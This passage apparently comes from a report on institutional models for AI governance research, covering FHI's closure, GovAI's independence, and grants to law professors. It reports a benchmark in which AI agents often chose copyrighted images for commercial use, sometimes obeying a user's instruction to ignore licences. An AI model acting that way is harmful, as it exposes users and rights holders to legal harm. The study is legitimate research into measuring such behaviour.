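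Senior staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom continued to direct the research. They discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. According to Ough, staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged that plan. Staff were reluctant to become independent because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

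### The 1996 email and the closure

On 9 January 2023, Bostrom (2023) published an apology for an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. In the apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. A university spokesperson told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that Oxford condemned the views in the strongest possible terms and was investigating.

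Oxford suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work. Former staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because it was a matter for the director. The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour on 10 August 2023. The university told him that it did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He then returned to his duties.

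In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Not everyone seems to have understood that this meant FHI would close. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer.

The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. Bostrom says that when he asked the university, he was told the email had not influenced the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him. The suspension may still have mattered, since it left FHI without its director for several months when it badly needed someone to negotiate. FHI's reputation had also suffered in late 2022 from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had planned large donations to research on humanity's long-term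 future before his business collapsed in a fraud scandal.

### Faculty bureaucracy

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford was much less specific, saying that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

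The two sides partly agree on this point, because Sandberg also describes a faculty without enough administrative capacity. A philosophy faculty that suddenly has to recruit biologists and engineers on short contracts might reasonably conclude that it can't cope. Staff believed the freezes were meant to throttle FHI, but no published account supports this with a document or a witness from the faculty.

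Limited administrative capacity probably doesn't fully explain the closure. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff and a similar interest in big questions about AI's future. Ough assumes the lab was meant as a replacement. It may need far less administration than FHI did, but its creation suggests that the faculty was also choosing which work to support.

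The timing is also hard to interpret. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson became chair in 2018. But the record donation and the launch of two training schemes that year also made the workload much heavier, so any chair might have become stricter.

### FHI's management

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of FHI's staff who became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues were treating the faculty's head of administration as an enemy. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure or told the right person. His experience suggests that a small institute could work within Oxford's rules if it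 was willing to learn them. He accepts that later resentments may have made it impossible to repair relations in this way.

Former staff describe minor offences. The university reprimanded them for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These incidents explain irritation better than a closure, but the university has never published its complaints, some of which may have been more serious.

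Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, made a more substantial criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had harmed FHI. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meant but told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter can't have caused the freeze, which was already in force, but the habits it describes began before the freeze did.

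Sandberg largely concedes the point in his final report. In a section on where FHI failed, he writes that it invested too little in university politics and personal relationships to keep a stable place in the faculty. It made serious mistakes several times in dealing with other parts of the university because staff misjudged how a message would be received. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions carry more weight than his complaints about Oxford because he worked at FHI for 18 years and regrets its closure.

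### Papers or ideas

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said the faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, appoint another, whereas he wanted to change subjects as the world changed.

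By Sandberg's count, FHI's handful of researchers produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, before the institute came to neglect journals. Philanthropic money with fewer conditions later removed much of the pressure to produce work that academics recognised, as FHI had hoped, but it also removed one of the faculty's main reasons to value the institute. So although Open Philanthropy's support paid for FHI's best years, it may also have weakened the institute's position at Oxford.

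Some of the doubts about quality came from inside FHI. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was low quality and had perhaps harmed the understanding of global risk. She also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic. One of the more popular entries in the 2019 list of threats was that too much research stayed in private documents and had little wider effect. A philosopher who judged FHI by its publications might therefore have been sceptical for reasons other than professional snobbery.

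A comparison within the faculty also suggests that bureaucracy does not fully explain FHI's closing. The Global Priorities Institute, whose research Ough considers easier for academics to recognise, outlived FHI. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, it received a four-year grant through Oxford in June 2021, while FHI's freeze was in force. Toby Ord, a philosopher who stayed at FHI to the end, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that its death had been "overdetermined". That seems right, since a faculty short of administrators will tend to assign them to centres whose work it respects and whose staff cause little trouble, and FHI did badly on both counts.

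### Advice for a successor

Sandberg's main advice about money is that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a large sum. But FHI's experience shows that a donor's flexibility is of limited use when the host controls the account, especially if the award depends on hiring. A donor supporting a university centre could ask the faculty to agree in advance who will process appointments and how quickly, and could pay for the administrators who do it.

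He still recommends short contracts, at least for an institute that can't dismiss unsuitable staff. The recommendation is questionable, because established scholars rarely give up a permanent post for a two- or three-year contract, and FHI already struggled to recruit senior people. Short contracts also made the institute easy to close, since the faculty only had to wait for them to expire.

Sandberg also recommends that a new institute shield unusual researchers from university procedures, but find people who understand both the researchers and the university and can explain each to the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh did this job for a few years, and FHI seems to have undervalued it. Sandberg advises adding structure as an institute grows, though he admits this is hard to do without becoming the kind of organisation FHI was trying to escape.

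Much of FHI's research continued because its former staff carried it on at AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits. By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues had joined Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.

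## The case for leaving with academic ties: how the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford

GovAI became independent in June 2021, during the philosophy faculty's hiring freeze and almost three years before FHI closed. The argument for the move is that once a research group is off a university's payroll and accounts, its director can hire and spend without asking a faculty, while its researchers can still write with professors, publish in journals and sometimes hold university posts. GovAI has grown fast on this model, but it took about three years and two separate moves to become fully independent, and at first it gave a leading role to an employee of an AI company.

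### What a research group has to replace

A university centre is usually not a separate legal entity, so a group that leaves needs another legal entity to employ its staff. GovAI wrote when it relaunched that it had temporary fiscal sponsorship from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same Oxford building. Under such an arrangement, an existing charity receives a project's donations and takes legal responsibility for its work. Effective Ventures, the charity through which FHI also received money for administration, later became GovAI's sponsor.

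The group also needed a board to supervise its director, as a faculty and university do for a centre's director. GovAI recruited five advisers: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The advisers had no legal power at first. Effective Ventures' trustees had the final say, although GovAI committed to following the advisers' recommendations.

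Funding was less of a problem for GovAI than for most new nonprofits. Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds all supported the relaunch. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, which also dates GovAI's independence to June 2021. The Open Philanthropy figure seems to include the 2020 grant, made while GovAI was still part of Oxford.

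Universities already have the government licence that British employers need to sponsor most skilled workers from abroad. Staff who leave a university can also lose access to journals and to the committee that approves research on human subjects, which matters to a group that surveys people. GovAI did not explain in its two announcements how it would handle any of this. Keeping university posts probably helped. At the relaunch, GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team.

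Garfinkel credits three colleagues, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, with much of the work of the move, which took several months. Fiscal sponsorship by Effective Ventures let GovAI leave Oxford quickly but postponed much of the administrative work. In 2024 GovAI had to repeat a good deal of the work of the move to leave Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the result as an American charity that controls a British nonprofit company, each with its own staff and directors. The advisory board became a board of directors. GovAI more than doubled its operations team that year, partly to take over work that the sponsor had done.

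### Why GovAI left

GovAI said it left because Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, and the university told the group that he could not combine it with an Oxford appointment. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding both positions. The group chose to become a nonprofit, with Dafoe as one of its leaders.

Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration. He repeats the point later in his history, blaming the university's bureaucracy in general. He does not mention DeepMind in his explanation.

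These accounts are mostly compatible. GovAI also wrote that it had considered setting up a nonprofit before the DeepMind job came up, because administrative overheads would be much lower and it could take on new activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Refusing a dual appointment is also a restriction, but it is easier to defend than the hiring freeze, because a university has good reason to worry about a professor working for a company he studies.

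The job offer explains the timing better than the restrictions do, but the restrictions help to explain why nobody appointed a new director, as a centre normally can. Under the faculty's hiring rules, FHI would have struggled to replace Dafoe with another political scientist. GovAI did not say whether anyone tried.

GovAI's and Sandberg's accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and neither includes Oxford's side. Each had reasons for telling it that way. GovAI was still sharing a building with FHI when it announced its departure, and several FHI staff needed the university's approval to join the new organisation, so a public attack on the faculty would have been unwise. Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed and was free to complain, but he was also explaining the failure of an institute he had loved.

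### A co-leader at DeepMind

A reader of the 2021 announcement objected that the new arrangement created a severe conflict of interest. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation of AI companies could lower Alphabet's share price. One question on GovAI's research agenda was what legal tools a state could use to control such companies. The reader asked how having a co-leader employed by one of them would affect GovAI's answers, and what GovAI might avoid studying.

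The reader originally added that the law obliges Alphabet to maximise its share price, but later withdrew this as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The objection doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can dislike regulation even if it has no duty to its shareholders to oppose it, and a senior employee may sincerely come to share its view.

GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation, and that its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not settled its conflict-of-interest rules, but expected to require people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, such as those about a published ranking of how responsibly AI laboratories behaved. It was aiming for a board with no majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. Dafoe would be only one of the leaders, and most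 people working with GovAI would be employed elsewhere and receive little supervision from it. GovAI did not take money from private companies.

Withdrawal works well for a ranking, because everyone can see the decision and who has an interest in it. It does much less to address the reader's worry that GovAI might avoid some subjects. Junior researchers can guess which subjects would embarrass a senior colleague and may never propose them, which leaves no project for the colleague to withdraw from. Having most collaborators employed elsewhere offers better protection, provided that their employers are not also AI companies.

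The reader then asked for a permanent ban on company money, arguing that even the hope of a future donation can influence researchers. Another suggestion was to require the whole board to approve any money from outside effective altruism. That rule would not have addressed GovAI's biggest dependence, because most of its money came from one funder within the movement, and that funder had its own views about AI policy.

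### The conflict policy and Dafoe's later role

Under GovAI's written policy, people with a moderate or strong conflict of interest should withdraw from the decision. Those with a strong conflict should also withhold their opinions if sharing them could plausibly bias the result. GovAI does not define either level. It "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", but this describes its practice and is not the permanent ban that the reader wanted. It also promises to refuse any donation that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy.

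Even so, this is stricter than GovAI's practice at Oxford. The university owned the centre, but the 2020 windfall report still listed OpenAI among its funders.

In May 2026 the published policy still described Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisers, although both arrangements had ended in 2024. Dafoe's formal influence has shrunk steadily. GovAI had announced him as a co-leader, but by the relaunch he was its president, with an advisory role, while Garfinkel ran the organisation. Dafoe and Cotra left the group of advisers when it became a formal board. In November 2026 GovAI's *Team* listed him as an affiliate and as senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind.

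Some evidence counts against the crudest version of the objection. In 2023, while Dafoe was still an adviser, GovAI researchers helped write an early paper on frontier regulation that considered licensing developers. This isn't conclusive, because a large company may welcome licences that smaller rivals can't afford. In 2025, after he had left the board, GovAI researchers addressed a more awkward subject for the companies by raising concerns about safety policies that let a developer relax its precautions if a competitor releases a risky model.

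GovAI's closest links to AI companies are now through people, and a rule about donations does not affect those links. Le Roux, who helped arrange the departure from Oxford, left in 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowship programme, also went to Anthropic. Three affiliates besides Dafoe work at Google DeepMind. GovAI researchers comment on companies' draft safety frameworks, which requires inside knowledge, and some of them may hope to work for those companies later. A university centre would have much the same problem, since its researchers can also leave for industry.

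### Money, staff and fellows

These figures come from GovAI's own reports. Staff numbers are for the end of the year, and fellows spend three months on a supervised research project.

| Year | Spending | Full-time staff | Fellows | Fellowship applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 12 | – |
| 2023 | $3.9 million | about 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

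*Annual Report 2025* gives 81 fellows in its detailed account of GovAI's fellowship, but 74 in Garfinkel's introduction. The fellowship started with a single group of four and very little structure. GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026, divided between London and Washington.

GovAI reports its spending more consistently than its income. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that it drew on $4.2 million in donations in 2023, some of it promised earlier. GovAI does not give a total for donations in 2024 or 2025. Open Philanthropy's published grants to GovAI in 2025 total about $6.2 million, a little over half of what GovAI spent that year, though some of the money may be for later years.

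Leaving Oxford freed GovAI from depending on a faculty but did not reduce its dependence on Open Philanthropy. GovAI has repeatedly said that it wants more donors. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to hire one in 2025. No one on its team page in November 2026 had fundraising in their job title. Its other supporters have included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and several individuals, but a serious cut by Open Philanthropy would probably force it to shrink.

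Independence can't explain all of the growth. Interest in AI policy rose sharply in 2023, when Britain held the first global AI safety summit, and any competent group in the field might have expanded. But FHI, which had many of the same supporters and worked on related questions, shrank under the faculty's freeze. The freedom to hire evidently mattered a great deal once funding was available.

There is less evidence of the promised saving on administration. Overheads made up $1.1 million of the $3.9 million GovAI spent in 2023. Of the 60 people on its team page in November 2026, about 25 worked in operations, recruitment, fellowships, communications or similar jobs. Some of them run programmes that FHI never had on this scale. GovAI still needs a lot of administrators, but they now answer to its own director and can't freeze its hiring.

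### Research since independence

GovAI says its main subject is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. Much of its work is more practical than Dafoe's 2018 agenda. In 2023 its researchers asked specialists from companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and found high agreement on many of them. They also studied how governments could use computing hardware to control AI development. Chips suit this purpose because they are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, and only a few companies make the best ones.

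GovAI also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one template, a developer argues that its model would add little to the risk of cyberattacks because the model is not good enough at hacking. This argument is short-lived because it fails as soon as the model gets good enough at it, and the developer must then show that its safeguards work.

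The threat modelling team tries to estimate harm from test results. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti considered an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, if precautions prevented most of the rise in capability, they would also prevent most of the extra deaths.

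GovAI has also moved into economics. Its researchers helped run a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. Another project found that building and running a large data centre costs about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, so American companies probably have other reasons for building in the Emirates. Officials are more likely to ask about these subjects than about the catastrophic risks that first attracted Open Philanthropy.

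GovAI sends papers to governments and has also lent staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. As a vice-chair, Anderljung helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Where the fellows went

Former fellows have taken jobs at Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places. About 60% had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were studying, had temporary jobs or worked in different fields.

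In a survey for the 2024 report, former fellows estimated that the programme had, on average, sped up their careers by a year and increased their impact by 50%. People are poor judges of what would have happened to them otherwise, and GovAI had chosen these fellows from a very large pool; in 2024 it received about 270 applications for every place. Many of them would surely have found good jobs without the programme. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out would be much more informative.

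GovAI's early members have done at least as well. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead it, later worked at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. But she was at GovAI while it was part of Oxford, so her career is equally good evidence for basing a centre at a university.

### GovAI in 2026

Garfinkel still leads the organisation. John Halstead directs its research, and Anderljung, who previously had that job, is now principal researcher. The board's four directors are Toner, McCauley, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, none of whom is from an AI company. Ding, who wrote the 2018 study of China's AI strategy, is now a professor at George Washington University. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, once managed FHI's relations with its faculty.

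GovAI's ties to Oxford have weakened. It moved to central London in April 2025 to be nearer officials and a larger pool of recruits, and Ord, the last director with an Oxford post, had left the board by November 2026. The strongest remaining link is the political scientist Robert Trager. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists him as GovAI's international governance lead, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. So Oxford does let a scholar combine a university post with a role at GovAI, although in 2021 it would not let Dafoe combine one with a role at DeepMind.

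## The case for funding professors inside existing faculties: UCLA, Touro, Jerusalem and Oxford

GovAI had to acquire a legal entity, a board and a large operations team before it could operate independently. A funder can avoid nearly all of that by funding a professor who already has a job. The university pays the professor's salary, so the grant pays for extra people, such as fellows or doctoral students. The professor also teaches students who would never apply for a specialist fellowship. When the grant ends, no institution has to find a new donor or close. A tenured professor can also reach conclusions the funder dislikes without risking their job.

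Open Philanthropy's academic grants fit this description only loosely. Richard Re was an assistant professor when UCLA received its grant, and Noam Kolt in Jerusalem still is one. Assistant professors have a salary but usually must earn tenure by publishing work the faculty values, which may limit how far they can pursue a donor's questions.

### Two fellows at UCLA

Helen Toner, now on GovAI's board, investigated the 2017 UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy. The money went to the Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE), which the law school had founded in 2009. According to UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy*, Open Philanthropy had recently made the school a separate grant to study climate engineering. Edward Parson, who led the AI project with Re, was a professor of environmental law.

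One of the two fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman, had graduated from Harvard Law School that year. The other, Elana Zeide, wrote about privacy and the use of data in education and hiring. In 2018 PULSE held a workshop called "AI in Strategic Context", and in March 2019 it launched AI PULSE, an online series of accessible papers. The series opened with eight pieces from the workshop, according to UCLA Law (2019).

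Both professors and both fellows wrote the introduction, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019). They observe that research on AI's effects on society tends to fall into two clusters: speculation about machines far more capable than people, and studies of harms that are already visible or close at hand. Open Philanthropy cared mainly about the first, while most lawyers who work on AI deal with clients or courts that have problems of the second kind. A law school was a reasonable place to try to connect the two.

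The project's largest event was a four-day Summer Institute on AI and Society, which it sponsored with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, in Edmonton in July 2019. Parson organised it with two computer scientists, Alona Fyshe and Dan Lizotte, and the three introduced the results in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*. They scheduled it next to a summer school on machine learning, and Amii's *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019) announced a joint session on the last day. In the second half, participants worked in small groups on problems of their own, which produced several of the AI PULSE papers. Evidently, a law professor with a modest events budget could bring lawyers and engineers together without founding a new institution.

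### The papers and their readers

The series has 18 papers, all from 2019 and 2020, according to PULSE. Their subjects include autonomous weapons, genetically modified organisms as a warning for AI governance, and whether AI could run an economy better than markets. One paper takes the form of a press release for an app that reduces road rage.

The University of California's online repository, eScholarship, counts how often people open or download each paper. In the last four months of 2024, the 18 papers received 1,346 requests, of which only 232 were downloads, according to eScholarship's *Breakdown by Item for September through December, 2024* (2024). In the next four months they received 1,378 requests, and 557 of these were for a single paper on "soft law" (standards and promises that guide behaviour although no court will enforce them), according to eScholarship's *History by Item for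 January through April, 2025* (2025). Ten of the papers had 50 requests or fewer, or at most about three a week.

These numbers are approximate and omit anyone who read the papers on the project's own website. They are respectable for short papers that were four or five years old, but they are not evidence of wide influence. The whole grant divided by 18 is about $85,000 a paper. That measure is unfair because the money mainly paid for two people's research time, and law fellows normally write for law reviews as well.

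The fellows' careers are a better result. Solow-Niederman left in 2019, a year before the planned three years were up, for a fellowship at Harvard and then a post at Iowa. She has been an associate professor at George Washington University since August 2023 and lists AI governance among her teaching and research interests. Zeide is also a professor now, according to *Elana Zeide*, a podcast biography from Tech Refactored. Both might have become professors without Open Philanthropy, since a fellowship is a normal step towards a law school job and other fellowships existed. Even so, the $1.5 million grant helped two people start careers in which they can teach the subject for decades.

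The project stopped, and in April 2025 eScholarship still listed the same 18 papers, with none added in more than four years. Re is no longer among the PULSE faculty. Parson is still at UCLA, where he directs an institute on climate change, and UCLA Law still names Zeide as its AI fellow. According to UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy now leads much of the law school's AI work. The law school runs the institute jointly with UCLA's engineering school.

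### A very small grant at Touro

Open Philanthropy gave Touro $19,783 for Gabriel Weil's research, a little over 1% of what it gave UCLA and less than GovAI spent on an average day in 2025. Weil argues that courts should make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. He was already a professor at Touro, so the grant did not have to cover his salary.

The funder loses little if a grant this small leads nowhere, and no programme depends on its renewal. But this approach works only when the funder can find a scholar who already has a promising idea and a salary. A much larger grant would not have made Weil proportionally more productive. Small grants also take more staff time per dollar if the funder investigates them as thoroughly as large ones.

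### Legal alignment in Jerusalem

Kolt holds a joint post in law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments across Oxford's faculties, but the Hebrew University had already created a post combining the two disciplines Kolt's research needs. His Governance of AI Lab is funded by the Israel Science Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026). Kolt does not say how much each contributes, but public research money should make the lab less dependent on philanthropists.

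The lab's main subject is legal alignment, which means designing AI systems that themselves act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Most AI law regulates the companies and people who build or use a system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, set out three ways in which designers could use law:

- **Its content:** an AI agent building a website would respect copyright, as a human employee should, even if the law imposes no duty on the agent itself.
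- **Its methods of interpretation:** a system with a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" would look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the rule, much as a judge might.
- **Its structures:** an AI assistant handling someone's money would follow the principles that bind human agents, by staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when the instructions are unclear.

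Their main argument is that law has more legitimacy than company rules. AI companies write most of the rules for their own models, with little public involvement, while democratic legislatures make law in public and courts test it in real disputes. Law also has established ways to resolve conflicts between rules, which a company's short list of principles may lack.

Legal alignment faces serious difficulties, many of which Kolt and colleagues raise themselves. The law does not cover much harmful behaviour, it varies between countries, and many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to machines. Some laws are unjust, and they might be harder to reform if AI systems never broke or challenged the law. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other safety work and ordinary regulation must supplement. That limit is sensible, but it means the approach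 helps least with new dangers that the law does not yet cover.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt adds that AI agents may, in the longer term, use contracts and courts for their own tasks and help write and enforce law. They could then influence the rules that are supposed to constrain them.

### Testing whether AI agents respect copyright

Zheng Hui of Cambridge, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham and Kolt tested a small part of this programme in *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026). They gave AI agents three commercial jobs: choosing the main picture for a web page, the design for merchandise such as T-shirts, and the images for an investor pitch. Each agent could pick from 200 photographs. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and half came from a commercial picture library. A lawful choice was always available, but because the researchers paired images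 of similar content and quality, an agent could reliably identify it only by opening a file's copyright notice.

The team ran each of 11 models 240 times for every combination of job and instruction. They also recruited 176 people without legal training. The figures below show the percentage of attempts that ended with a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three jobs, for two of the models and the human participants.

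| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than an agent picking at random, which would choose a copyrighted picture half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model overall, did only somewhat better. The team examined 100 failures. In about 45, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 others, it opened the notice but then lost track of the answer or assumed that the user had already bought the rights.

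The oddest result, in the last column, is that all seven proprietary models behaved better when told to ignore licences than when nobody mentioned the subject. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt compliance. The four open-weights models, whose files anyone can download and run, did worse when told to ignore licences, and the researchers suggest that they were obeying the user. That can't fully explain Llama 4 Scout's result, because merely ignoring licences should produce a rate of about 50%. Something else, perhaps the file names or their order, must have steered it towards the commercial pictures.

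The comparison with people is rough, since there were apparently only about 15 participants for each combination of job and instruction. The test also covers one narrow question of American law and excludes cases where a fair use defence might succeed, and its newest models date from December 2025. But it turns a legal duty into something a developer can measure. Building it took both legal and technical knowledge, which a lab spanning the two subjects is well placed to provide.

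### Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

The Oxford Martin School launched a programme on managing AI's risks in September 2023, while FHI was still open (*New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero*, 2023). Open Philanthropy made an award to the programme, by then called the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in March 2025, 11 months after FHI closed. The award is worth just over £1 million a year, according to figures from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was evidently still willing to fund this subject at Oxford.

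FHI belonged to a single faculty, whereas the initiative is in the Martin School. The school's *Research funding* (2023) call was for "high-risk high-reward" ideas that ordinary funders would not support. But the Martin School had also provided most of FHI's early money, so its support alone does not protect a centre. Who manages the staff and students probably matters more.

Open Philanthropy funds a technical programme that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative runs with the Department of Engineering Science. The initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) announced plans to support four to eight doctoral students and hold two conferences each year. Applicants can propose a project directly to a department such as Computer Science, which already recruits and supervises doctoral students. The initiative now lists eight doctoral students, who can study questions such as how to monitor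 computing power or evaluate models. Professors of engineering and computer science are also involved, so several established academics have a stake in the programme's success.

It also has two directors, Robert Trager of GovAI and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning. If either left, the other could keep the initiative running, at least for a time. FHI had no comparable deputy when Oxford suspended Bostrom.

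The initiative does more policy work than one might expect of a doctoral programme. In early 2025 it published a report on AI safety with the Carnegie Endowment and two Chinese organisations, and brought officials, companies and academics together to discuss developers' safety frameworks. The Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality* records that the initiative's researchers have since told members of Parliament that Britain cannot count on continued access to the most advanced AI. The school also points to affiliates in senior positions at the EU AI Office and Britain's AI institute in *Governing AI for the public good* (2026). That is weak evidence of influence, because an affiliate's main employer may deserve the credit.

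Outside ties bring the same conflicts of interest that GovAI faced. Joslyn Barnhart, a visiting fellow announced in 2025, works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, though a visiting fellow has much less say than Dafoe would have had as head of a centre.

### When the grant ends or the professor moves

The obvious objection to funding professors is that a programme may end with the grant, or when its leader takes another job. UCLA's record largely supports this. The series stopped at about the time the three years were due to end, and it did not resume even though one of the two professors stayed. Parson already had another field to return to, and no one's job at the law school depended on AI PULSE continuing.

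When a scholar moves, the field suffers less than the university they leave, provided the funder is willing to keep funding them at the new one, as Open Philanthropy did when Dafoe went from Yale to Oxford. Kolt could probably take much of his research elsewhere too, though a new employer might not offer him a joint post. Touro had no programme to lose if a professor left.

The Martin School expects its programmes to continue after its funding ends. According to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Oxford Martin School*, it asks applicants how they would do so, and the proposals it receives are usually led from more than one department. *Ideas into Action*, the school's account of its first decade, describes the school as a "kickstarter" and reports that many early programmes became independently funded institutes. Others ended, and *3D Printing for Brain Repair* lists many former programmes. The school's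 own funding is also competitive, and in October 2025 it chose four new programmes from more than 60 proposals (Oxford Martin School, 2025).

Open Philanthropy's four years of funding at Oxford should end in early 2029. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so students who start in autumn 2026 or later may still be writing their theses then. Their departments can keep supervising them, whereas FHI's researchers on short contracts could not rely on such support, but someone will have to pay for the next intake and the postdoctoral staff. At UCLA, Parson holds a named chair in environmental law and directs a permanent climate institute, and both outlasted the AI grant. If Open Philanthropy wants a law school to keep teaching AI governance after the fellows leave, it may need to endow a similar chair.

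## The case for an independent legal institute: the Institute for Law & AI

A legislator's staff may need to know within days whether a draft AI bill would survive a court challenge, but law professors choose their own subjects and publish when a journal is ready. Law firms can answer quickly, but they work for paying clients. An independent institute can employ full-time lawyers to help officials at short notice, and let some of those lawyers develop ideas that no official has asked for yet. LawAI tries to do both. Its founders once considered setting up a centre at a law school, and it still relies heavily on professors, but it raises its own money, mostly from donors it does not name.

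### From a Harvard student group to LawAI

The idea came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the organisation's roots at the law school to 2019. O'Keefe, the lead author of the windfall clause report, is now LawAI's director of research.

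By the time the Legal Priorities Project announced its launch in 2020, it had registered as a charity, hosted a seminar at Harvard, run its first summer fellowship and raised two rounds of money from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Its founders were still deciding whether to affiliate with a university, and thought they might set up a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years. The organisation, now called LawAI, has remained independent.

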